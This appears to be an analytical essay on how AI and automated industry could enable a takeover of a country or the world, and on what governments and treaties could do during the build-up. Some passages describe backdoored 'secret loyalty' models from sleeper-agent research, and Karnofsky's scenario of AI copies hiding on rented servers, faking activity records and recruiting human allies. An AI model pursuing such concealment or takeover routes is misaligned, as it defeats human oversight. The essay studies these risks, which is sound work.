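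Keeping a country under control takes far more force if the population resists. The United States has two to three police officers per 1,000 people. James Quinlivan of the RAND Corporation found in 1995 that governments and foreign armies facing serious unrest had often needed about 20 security personnel per 1,000. Later research found little evidence for a fixed threshold. At 20 per 1,000, the United States would need 6.8 million people, or about 1.7 million robots if each did the work of four people.

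No such robots exist in 2026, and even in Binder's fast model, making that many would take several years. A group that seized power openly would therefore need many soldiers and police to cooperate during the early build-up. A leader who appeared to be acting lawfully might need only the existing police, so the industrial lag offers much less protection against a gradual takeover than against a violent one.

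### Weapons that still need crews

Enough cheap weapons already exist for a small automated force. Ukraine made more than two million drones in 2024. People steered most of them, though some could follow a target by themselves at the end of the flight. Better software could let one person command thousands, which might be enough for a coup against an unprepared government.

Whole armed forces are harder to automate because people load, refuel and repair their equipment. The US Government Accountability Office found that only about 55% of American F-35 fighters were fit to fly a mission in March 2023, even with large maintenance crews. A group that controlled the software of every F-35 but lost its technicians would soon have very few working aircraft. Drones that fly once and explode avoid most of this maintenance, but somebody still has to store, charge and launch them.

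Command systems are another obstacle because armies, navies and air forces use different networks and suppliers, and some units can act without a network at all. Governments would remove part of that protection if they gave a single AI system access to every service to coordinate them better.

### Hacking: the British evidence

Hackers need only computers and connections, so this route depends least on new industry. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

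By 24 November the UK's cyber agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap AI models with tools that security testers had designed to look for weaknesses. These systems work quickly, search exhaustively and learn immediately from failed attempts. Attackers reportedly used one of them, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October.

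The agency also found that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that defenders could easily detect them. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is evidence against the idea that AI can already break into any system. But the evidence comes mainly from criminals and spies using cheap tools, so it shows only the minimum that a superintelligent hacker could do.

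A stronger sign came a week later. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though its designers hadn't planted a flaw in it, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The agency responded with NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and advised organisations to connect less of their equipment to the internet. It also expects attackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure, as RUSI reports in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. (RUSI is a British defence think tank.)

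Breaking into a power company is much easier than running it against the wishes of its staff. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours. The British evidence makes widespread disruption seem more likely, but it is little help in judging whether hackers could keep control of what they broke into.

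Automation would weaken this defence. A robot-run power station might have no staff who knew how to operate it, and perhaps no manual switches. So hacking could become a better route to lasting control as the build-up went on, unless the builders kept controls that people could use.

### Persuasion and money

AI can already change political opinions, though only moderately. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political questions with AI models that are now outdated. Conversations with the better models shifted opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

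A shift of that size could decide a close election, and some leaders would need nothing more. But the participants had agreed to take part, and they weren't hearing from an equally persuasive AI on the other side. We also can't infer much from the results about whether AI could persuade a general to commit treason. A superintelligent system might do better by studying a few important people closely and offering each what they most wanted.

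Money could buy help from people who weren't persuaded. AI could earn it by trading, writing software or inventing drugs, using computers and companies that already exist. But an owner can spend that money only while banks and governments cooperate. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves within days of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A company trying to buy an army could lose access to its accounts even faster, if the authorities noticed and still controlled the banks.

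### The AI that everyone relies on

A supplier could gain power over its customers without attacking them. Software companies can already disrupt many customers at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying hospital treatment. That was an accident, and technicians repaired most of the machines within days. A company whose AI ran ministries and factories could deliberately cause much more harm, especially if the technicians needed for repairs also relied on its AI.

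Davidson's main worry about this route is secret loyalty. A developer, or a few of its employees, could train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help them take power. Governments might then install the model in their offices and armed forces.

Experiments show that training can hide behaviour of this kind. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023, and code with security holes when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a secret goal. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the goal within three days, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not find it.

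Inspectors with full access therefore have a reasonable chance of catching a secret loyalty, at least in models like those. Their chances would be worse if the hidden goal came from an AI much more capable than the inspectors. Using models from several developers would also help, because plotters would have to corrupt each one separately.

### Could AI win without an industrial lead?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AI systems no smarter than people could overthrow humanity if they all cooperated, even if they started with no factories or armies of their own. He sets aside whether they would want to.

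The argument starts from the number of copies of an AI that could be run, which is large because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level system appears around 2036. The computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would be over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

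Those copies could earn money, hack computers and recruit human allies by promises or threats. The allies could rent buildings and servers in their own names, giving the AIs a headquarters that the authorities might not recognise. The AIs could use it to design weapons and set up factories. They could also stay on their developer's computers and fake the records of what they were doing. Karnofsky therefore expects industry to matter only after the AIs have a secure place to build it.

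Binder's figures imply that ten million leading chips could run about 38 million human-level AIs at once, so Karnofsky's numbers would require many more chips. Even 38 million AIs would far outnumber any army or intelligence service, but the comparison is misleading because software can't guard a building as soldiers can. An AI on a rented server depends on whoever controls access to the building and its electricity.

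Karnofsky accepts that people could attack or shut down the sites that house most of the servers. The AIs would therefore have to stay hidden or useful until they had enough protection. That is much easier if AI already runs companies, robots and weapons around the world, as Karnofsky expects, than if a few laboratories keep it to themselves.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo disputes the idea that a group must be stronger than everyone else combined before it can take over. He cites three small expeditions that won enormous power. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he held the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque,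 usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized important ports around the Indian Ocean.

Steel, horses and ships gave these men an advantage, but Kokotajlo thinks they also needed experience in conquest and diplomacy. They knew when to bargain, when to break a promise and how to turn local enemies against each other. An AI with a similar advantage in cunning might win by using other people's armies, with few new weapons of its own.

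Historians have objected that this account leaves out much of what defeated the Aztecs. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall stresses that the Spaniards' native allies greatly outnumbered them. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and others who had suffered under Aztec power fought at Tenochtitlán for their own reasons. Smallpox also swept through the city, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives the epidemic as much weight as Spanish arms and strategy.

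Kokotajlo replies that disease didn't help Afonso, and that the Aztecs would still have greatly outnumbered Cortés's men even if disease had made them 90% weaker. Critics answer that such an epidemic also destroys the chain of command, leaving survivors unable to use their numbers. Kokotajlo later read more history and says in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall view hasn't changed.

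The allies support part of Kokotajlo's argument, since Cortés ended up ruling people whose soldiers had won the war for him. But he still needed their large army. An AI would need to find similar allies, and modern governments know far more about one another than the Aztecs knew about Spain. Successful conquerors are also easier to remember than failed ones. About 300 men marched into Florida with Pánfilo de Narváez in 1528, and only four survived to reach Mexico.

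Lasting control took much longer than the first victories. An Inca army besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco in 1536, and the last independent Inca stronghold fell only in 1572, forty years after Pizarro captured the emperor. Meanwhile, Spain kept sending ships, settlers and weapons. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, and merchants continued to carry spices through the Red Sea.

The British East India Company is a closer parallel for an AI company. In 1757 its commander, Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal after secretly winning over one of the ruler's generals. Eight years later the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it used the revenue to pay a growing army of Indian soldiers. It still depended on those soldiers in 1857, when many of them rebelled. The British won the war, but Parliament took India away from the company the next year. Robot soldiers would have removed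 the risk of mutiny, but Parliament might still have taken control.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear forces may be the strongest obstacle to control of the whole world, because some of them can survive almost any attack. Britain has kept at least one submarine with nuclear missiles at sea at all times since 1969. Each submarine carries a letter, handwritten by the prime minister, that tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and hacking can't change what it says.

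Disarming a large nuclear power requires near-perfect success. Suppose a country has 200 mobile missile launchers, roughly as many as Russia has, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker will destroy all 200 only 13% of the time, and two will survive on average. The attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95% per launcher to have a 90% chance of destroying them all.

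Superintelligence could improve those odds. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. AI could combine satellite images, radio signals and sonar to track launchers and submarines. A hidden flaw in the missiles' control systems would be even more dangerous because it could disable many missiles at once, so the chances of disabling each one would no longer be independent.

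Shooting down the surviving nuclear weapons would take a lot of industry. In 2025 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for use against intercontinental missiles, and had taken about 13 years to install them. Russia has about 1,700 nuclear warheads deployed on long-range missiles and at bomber bases. Firing two interceptors at each warhead would take 3,400 interceptors, nearly 80 times the number in Alaska and California, and present interceptors often miss even in tests. Unless AI finds a way to disable the weapons before launch, this part of world control probably has to wait for new factories.

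Nuclear weapons give much less protection against gradual change. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia by lorry to destroy bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, and Russia didn't respond with a nuclear attack. A country that expanded its industry year after year might never do anything that a rival thought worth a nuclear war, even if it eventually outgrew everyone else.

These weapons also wouldn't stop a takeover inside a country that has them. A group that seized power in Washington, Moscow or Beijing would inherit the arsenal, which would make it much harder for foreigners to help the opposition. Deterrence could therefore preserve several powerful states while allowing permanent control within each one.

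### Attacks on data centres

Rivals could try to stop a takeover by destroying the computers behind it. Large data centres can't be moved, and their buildings and power connections are easy to spot in satellite images. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that countries would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, first by hacking and if necessary by bombing. They expect this threat to discourage such attempts.

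The industrial lag strengthens this threat. If an attack destroyed most of a leader's chips, replacing them could take years, and the leader might depend on foreign factories for the new ones. A country whose power rested on AI officials and AI-guided weapons could suddenly become weak.

But the attackers would have to act in time, and a software intelligence explosion might take only months, inside buildings that looked the same as before. Bombing data centres in the United States or China could also start a nuclear war, so a rival might hesitate until it was sure of the danger. Even if a leader with a million servers lost 99% of them, the remaining 10,000 could run about 300,000 human-level AIs around the clock.

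That would probably be too few to run a large country, but enough to plan a recovery. So attacks on data centres are more likely to delay a takeover than to prevent one, unless the attackers can also stop the leader from getting new chips.

### Early direction, later control

Both views of the industrial lag can be partly right. Within the first year or two, whoever controls the AI directing the build-up could make one outcome much more likely, long before anyone had enough material power to make it permanent.

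The AI produced by a software intelligence explosion would choose factory sites and suppliers, design the robots and write the software that controls them. The first factories would install this software in the machines they built. If it contained a rule that robots must obey a particular company or ministry, the rule would spread as factories and robots multiplied, without anyone having to seize a factory.

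Other people would still own most of the economy at that stage. Even if investors put 13% of American GDP into an automated sector, it would account for only about a quarter of total output after three years. Workers, foreign suppliers and the owners of older plants could refuse to cooperate. But they would first have to notice the danger and agree on what to do, and they might get their advice from the same AI.

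Control at home would become much harder to challenge once robots could replace soldiers, police and repair crews. That might take five to ten years in an ordinary build-up. Control over other nuclear powers would take longer, if it was possible at all. A new kind of weapon, such as self-replicating nanobots, could make both happen sooner.

Whoever directs AI early on would have less influence over later arrangements if several developers had AI of similar quality. If the leading developer were only about six months ahead, different factories might run on rival systems, and a government could compare the systems' recommendations. A single supplier is most likely to determine the direction for everyone if its lead grows during the software intelligence explosion or if a government gives it a monopoly.

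Changing course would become harder each year. A parliament that found a secret loyalty in an AI model in the second year could order the developer to retrain the model and switch off the robots that used it. By the eighth year, the same order could shut down power stations and water systems, and the police enforcing it might be robots running the same model.

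## What could be settled during the build-up, and would anyone settle it?

If the first doubling takes about four years, governments would have that long to make lasting arrangements. Whether they would use the time depends on which decisions can safely wait and whether rivals would keep to an agreement that slowed their growth.

### Decisions that can wait

There is a reasonable case for leaving most of these decisions until later. If superintelligence does what people want, it will solve hard problems better than they can now. If it doesn't, it may take control, and then no earlier agreement about robots or space will matter.

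*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this argument for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand just before AI transforms drug discovery will add little, because AI will soon do the same work much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later, though they want a few people to study it now.

They think waiting is a mistake when a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. A group that seized a country using moderately capable AI would also control whatever superintelligence the country built afterwards, so nobody else could ask it to restore the old government.

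Governments can sometimes postpone the problem itself. For example, they could agree not to send probes to settle other solar systems until they have had time to take advice on how to divide them. They would give up almost nothing today by agreeing to this, because nobody can build such probes yet. They would give up far more by postponing the industrial build-up, since they would lose the extra output for every year of delay.

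### Opportunities that close early

Some opportunities may disappear before good advice arrives, partly because early rules tend to last. The Outer Space Treaty has hardly changed in almost 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements about space by around 2027. Rules on autonomous weapons could also affect how many drones countries build later.

Other opportunities close because people need years to negotiate a treaty, train officials or replace a leader, and superintelligence might not make these processes much faster. The politicians and chief executives in charge when the software explosion begins would probably remain in charge for much of the first doubling, so voters and company boards would have to choose good leaders before the explosion.

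AI researchers would lose their influence especially early. They could refuse to work for any company that crossed certain lines, but only until AI could do their jobs. That would happen during the software phase, years before robots replaced most factory workers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also point to the "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing rules without knowing who will benefit from them. Before anyone has superintelligence, the United States and China could each promise that, if it gets there first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything should prefer a guaranteed 20%, because the first fifth of an enormous amount is worth more to it than the last fifth. Once a country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

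Whether such a deal is possible depends on how much governments value a larger share. Suppose a government values a share x of future resources at √x, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as all of it. If it would win everything with probability p and otherwise get nothing, it should accept any guaranteed share above p².

If the United States put its chance at 75% and China put its own at 60%, they would accept shares of 56% and 36%. Those add up to 92%, so they could make a deal even though they can't both be right about their chances. If both put their chances at 80%, each would want 64%, and no division would satisfy both. Overconfidence does more damage if governments care mainly about being stronger than their rivals. Each might then value resources in direct proportion to its share, and there would be no deal whenever their estimated chances added up to more than 100%.

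Some of this uncertainty could remain after the software explosion. A country that had lost the race to superintelligence might still hope to build factories faster than its rival, so both sides could want a guarantee. Inside the leading country, the winners would be clearer. Almost all Americans might agree today that no small group should take complete control of the government, but people who came to expect a place in such a group would start to resist limits on it.

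### What the build-up would leave open

Governments could decide at any point how to share the output of automated factories, but the largest payments would have to come late. On the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, members of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, describe a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 and pay citizens a dividend of $1 million a year. Paying that to 340 million Americans would cost $340 trillion a year, about 11 times present US GDP. Even if all output went to the dividend, the economy would first have to double about three and a half times. Citizens would therefore be relying on whoever controlled the machines by then to keep the promise.

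Owning part of the machines would give citizens a stronger claim. In November 1976, seven months before oil began to flow through the state's new pipeline, Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a permanent fund. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the yearly dividend, which the state started paying in 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. A public fund that owned robots would need legal protection for its payments as well as its capital.

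Such a fund would do best to buy early. If it owned 10% of the automated sector and reinvested at the same rate as everyone else, it would keep its 10% as the sector grew. Once the sector had doubled four times, a newcomer would have to buy 16 times as much machinery to get the same share. Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, argued in an interview with Forethought that the privatisation of returns is already concentrating wealth, and that inheritance would matter far more after automation.

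Military limits are more urgent because countries could multiply their weapons before the whole economy doubled. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. The United States, Britain and Japan kept to those limits for over a decade, but they competed in building cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't restrict. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Drones would be harder to limit than cruisers, since a country can make them in ordinary workshops and store them in warehouses.

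Claims in space could wait longer, at least until someone was close to launching a self-replicating factory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests restrictions on taking resources in space, up to a complete ban on owning or using them. A clear ban would make other countries more likely to intervene while they still could. They would also know when to act, because early-warning satellites can detect the heat of a large rocket soon after launch.

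### What inspectors could count

The physical build-up would be much easier to monitor than the software explosion. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 19 square kilometres of factory floor. A 10-gigawatt solar farm would cover about 200 square kilometres. Commercial satellites can photograph sites of that size often enough to track construction, and even poor countries can buy the pictures.

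Inspectors could also count what leaves a factory. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspections lasted 13 years.

Robots would be harder to inspect than missiles, because the same robot could work in a factory or fight as a soldier. Inspectors could count robots to learn how many a government could turn into soldiers, but they would also have to examine the control software to learn which orders the robots would obey. Governments would worry that these inspections would expose military secrets.

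AI might help with this. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI negotiators that could see both sides' secrets, report only the deal they reached and forget everything else. An AI inspector could similarly report only whether a country had broken the rules. But both governments would first have to trust the model, and a secret loyalty could be hard to find.

Inspection can still work if it catches cheating before the cheat gains much. Suppose countries agree to let industry double every two years, and one secretly doubles its industry every year. If the others find out after six months, its industry will be only about 19% larger than the agreement allows. If the limit were one doubling every two months and the cheat doubled every month, its industry would be eight times the permitted size after six months. Inspection is therefore most useful in the first years of the build-up.

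Agreement would also be more likely during those years because the leader would still need things from chipmakers, mine owners and workers, and so would have a reason to bargain. Plentiful AI advice would help governments predict consequences and find deals that benefited both sides.

That advice would help only if leaders used it. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that British and American officials working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best public models. They also worried that politicians might prefer AI advisers that flattered them and helped with their selfish plans. Small countries might have to rent their AI advisers from a company in the country they were negotiating with.

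### Would competition break an agreement?

Binder thinks that attempts to prevent an industrial explosion would fail. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits. If the United States gave up the technology but China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both gave it up, they would have to keep robots and AI out of every other country indefinitely, and Binder thinks some country would let them in because doing so could make it vastly richer within a few years.

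This is a strong argument against a permanent ban. It is weaker against a temporary one, because a small country that welcomed robots would still need advanced chips, and a handful of governments could stop their companies from selling it any. The ban would become less effective as the country learned to make its own chips or manage with older ones.

Competition is also less of a problem for agreements that let growth continue. Two countries could divide the Moon's resources or require human approval for nuclear launches without slowing their factories. Sharing output with citizens would be harder because whatever they consume can't go into new factories. A government that gave its people a generous share might fall behind one that didn't, unless both had agreed on a minimum.

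The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how an agreement can deal with countries that stay outside. It phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with non-members. Every country eventually joined. But members gave up little, because chemical companies had affordable substitutes. Slowing automation could cost countries several times their present income. Countries that join an agreement may also cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous weapons programme after signing it.

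### Do authoritarian states build faster?

A government that controls its people's spending can put more of the country's output into factories, and it can build them over local objections. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that higher saving and weaker environmental rules could let authoritarian countries expand faster, perhaps shifting power decisively away from democracies. In a podcast for Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson consider whether such a country could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance.

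Binder's model of the American economy gives a rough idea of how much a higher investment rate would help. If plants run around the clock and take half a year to build, a democracy that invested only 30% of its output would quadruple its energy output two and a half years later than a dictatorship that invested 70%. If the democracy could invest half its output, the gap would shrink to about seven months. The United States spent around 40% of its output on World War II and held elections throughout, so democracies can make sacrifices of this size when voters feel threatened, but they might not do so just to stay ahead in robots.

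Building speed depends on more than the type of government. China builds robot factories in about half the time most Western countries take, but democratic Taiwan is among the fastest places to build chip factories, and Japanese builders hold the record for the fastest construction of a nuclear reactor. Many dictatorships build badly because officials steal the money or nobody dares to report mistakes. AI managers could reduce both problems, which might help badly run dictatorships more than well-run democracies.

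An automated dictatorship might not stagnate as the Soviet Union did. Soviet growth slowed to a crawl despite decades of heavy investment. The economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer argued in 1995 that a major reason was that Soviet planners couldn't easily replace workers with machines, so each additional machine added less and less output. Robots would remove that limit, so a rate of investment that brought the Soviet economy little benefit might keep an automated one growing.

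If the United States led in AI while China expected to lead in industry, both would have reasons to bargain, but neither could easily trust the other. American leaders would fear that China would abandon the deal once its factories were ahead, while Chinese leaders would fear that the United States would use its better AI against them before then.

### Thirteen years of talks

Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons for 13 years when they met in Geneva in November 2026. "Diplomats are very slow," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on rules for machines that can kill without human control. Instead, the meeting agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

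Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on killer robots, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks took place under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

If the economy doubled in four years, two more years of talks would take up half of that time. If it then doubled again in two years and every year after that, it would grow about 500-fold in 13 years, unless it ran out of resources first. But the main obstacle in Geneva was that powerful governments didn't want a treaty, rather than how fast diplomats could write one.

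When those governments want a treaty, they can finish one quickly. In July 1963, after years of failed talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators took ten days in Moscow to agree to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how to check for them.

National laws also take time to come into force. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would create a regulator in the US Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A software explosion could be over by then, but the factory build-up would be less far along. Even if the automated sector received 13% of GDP, after 18 months it would produce only about a tenth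 as much as the old economy. The law might therefore take effect in time to regulate most of the robots, but too late to regulate the AI that designed them.

The executive branch can move faster. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's superintelligence task force, SI Force, has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Finding auditors who understand the models and can report honestly on them may take longer.

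Legislators could also pass a law in advance that takes effect when AI reaches a certain point. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. A government could then set up its regulator before the software explosion. Someone would still have to measure whether AI had reached the trigger, and METR's examination of Anthropic showed how much an outside evaluator depends on data the company controls.

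Deciding faster has its own risks. If the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had moved ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American discussions, later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within a day, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States had four years to use its lead in atomic weapons, from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. It had very few bombs for most of that time. The table gives US government figures for the American stockpile and outside estimates for the Soviet one.

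| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |

The figures depend partly on the time of year of the count, and another widely used series gives 235 American bombs for 1949. Both series show a tiny stockpile that grew quickly near the end of the monopoly.

Industrial problems kept the number of bombs low at first. Plutonium came from three reactors at Hanford in Washington State, where radiation was making the graphite swell. Operators shut down the oldest reactor in 1946 to preserve it and ran the others at reduced power. Many scientists had also left the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos after the war. In April 1947 officials told President Harry Truman how few bombs he had and that none was ready for use. A team of about 40 specialists needed around two days to assemble a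 bomb, and in 1948 only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

Better designs then helped relieve the shortage. In the spring of 1948, the United States tested bombs that used plutonium and uranium more efficiently. The laboratory could get more weapons from the same material, and the stockpile more than tripled the following year.

Even so, the bombs might not have won a war. In May 1949 an American military committee led by General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but wouldn't by itself stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe or make the Soviet Union surrender.

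The Americans also tried to control the supply of uranium. In 1944 they and the British set up a trust to buy as much of the world's ore as they could. But the Soviet Union found poorer ore in its own territory and put huge numbers of miners to work in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Spies at Los Alamos, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviets details of the American bomb. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly with a test in 1949, about four years before mid-1953, the date the CIA had thought most likely.

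### The Baruch Plan

American officials did try to settle the matter by agreement while they were ahead. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser, proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and still have plants on theirs.

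The AI Futures Project's plan for 2040 contains a similar idea, "mutually assured compute destruction", under which some American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could presumably destroy them if the United States broke the agreement.

Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen as a negotiator, presented a tougher version of the atomic plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working.

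Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons, then destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect, and work out the controls afterwards. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. In July the United States exploded two bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll, which did not help build trust. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed Soviet agreement, and it never took effect.

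Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making its own. Joseph Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945 and probably wouldn't have stopped it even if Baruch had dropped his demand to remove the veto, which some historians blame for the failure.

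The failure fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about the veil of ignorance, since everyone already knew who had the bomb. Negotiators agreed on the Outer Space Treaty within about seven months in 1966, before either superpower had landed anyone on the Moon. That comparison only partly supports the argument, because the Moon had little immediate military or economic value and both sides gave up less.

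### How an AI lead would differ

Superintelligence could help its owner design better bombs, repair the Hanford reactors or run a police force, none of which a stockpile of bombs could do. The owner could therefore use superintelligence to extend its lead. It would also have more ways to use power without starting a war. American leaders could use AI for spying, persuasion or sabotage every day, whereas they couldn't easily threaten to destroy Moscow over every disagreement.

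A rival might also not know how far behind it was. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test within days, and Truman announced the test within a month. A company could develop superintelligence inside an existing data centre without producing a comparable signal. Other governments would have to rely on spies, leaks or the company's own statements, and they might not find out until its AI began directing the build-up.

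The American government owned all the country's atomic bombs, and Congress placed the programme under a civilian commission. Private companies own today's leading AI, so a government would have to gain some control over them before it could make promises about AI to another country. Several companies are also within months of each other, whereas the Soviet Union needed four years to catch up with the United States. An agreement on AI might therefore have to include more parties from the start.

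Nuclear inspectors in 1946 could have looked for uranium mines and reactors, but AI inspectors would have much more trouble finding every copy of a model that fits on an ordinary hard drive. An agreement would have to focus on the chips and power stations that run the models and the factories that make robots, so it would need to start before those had spread too widely to count.
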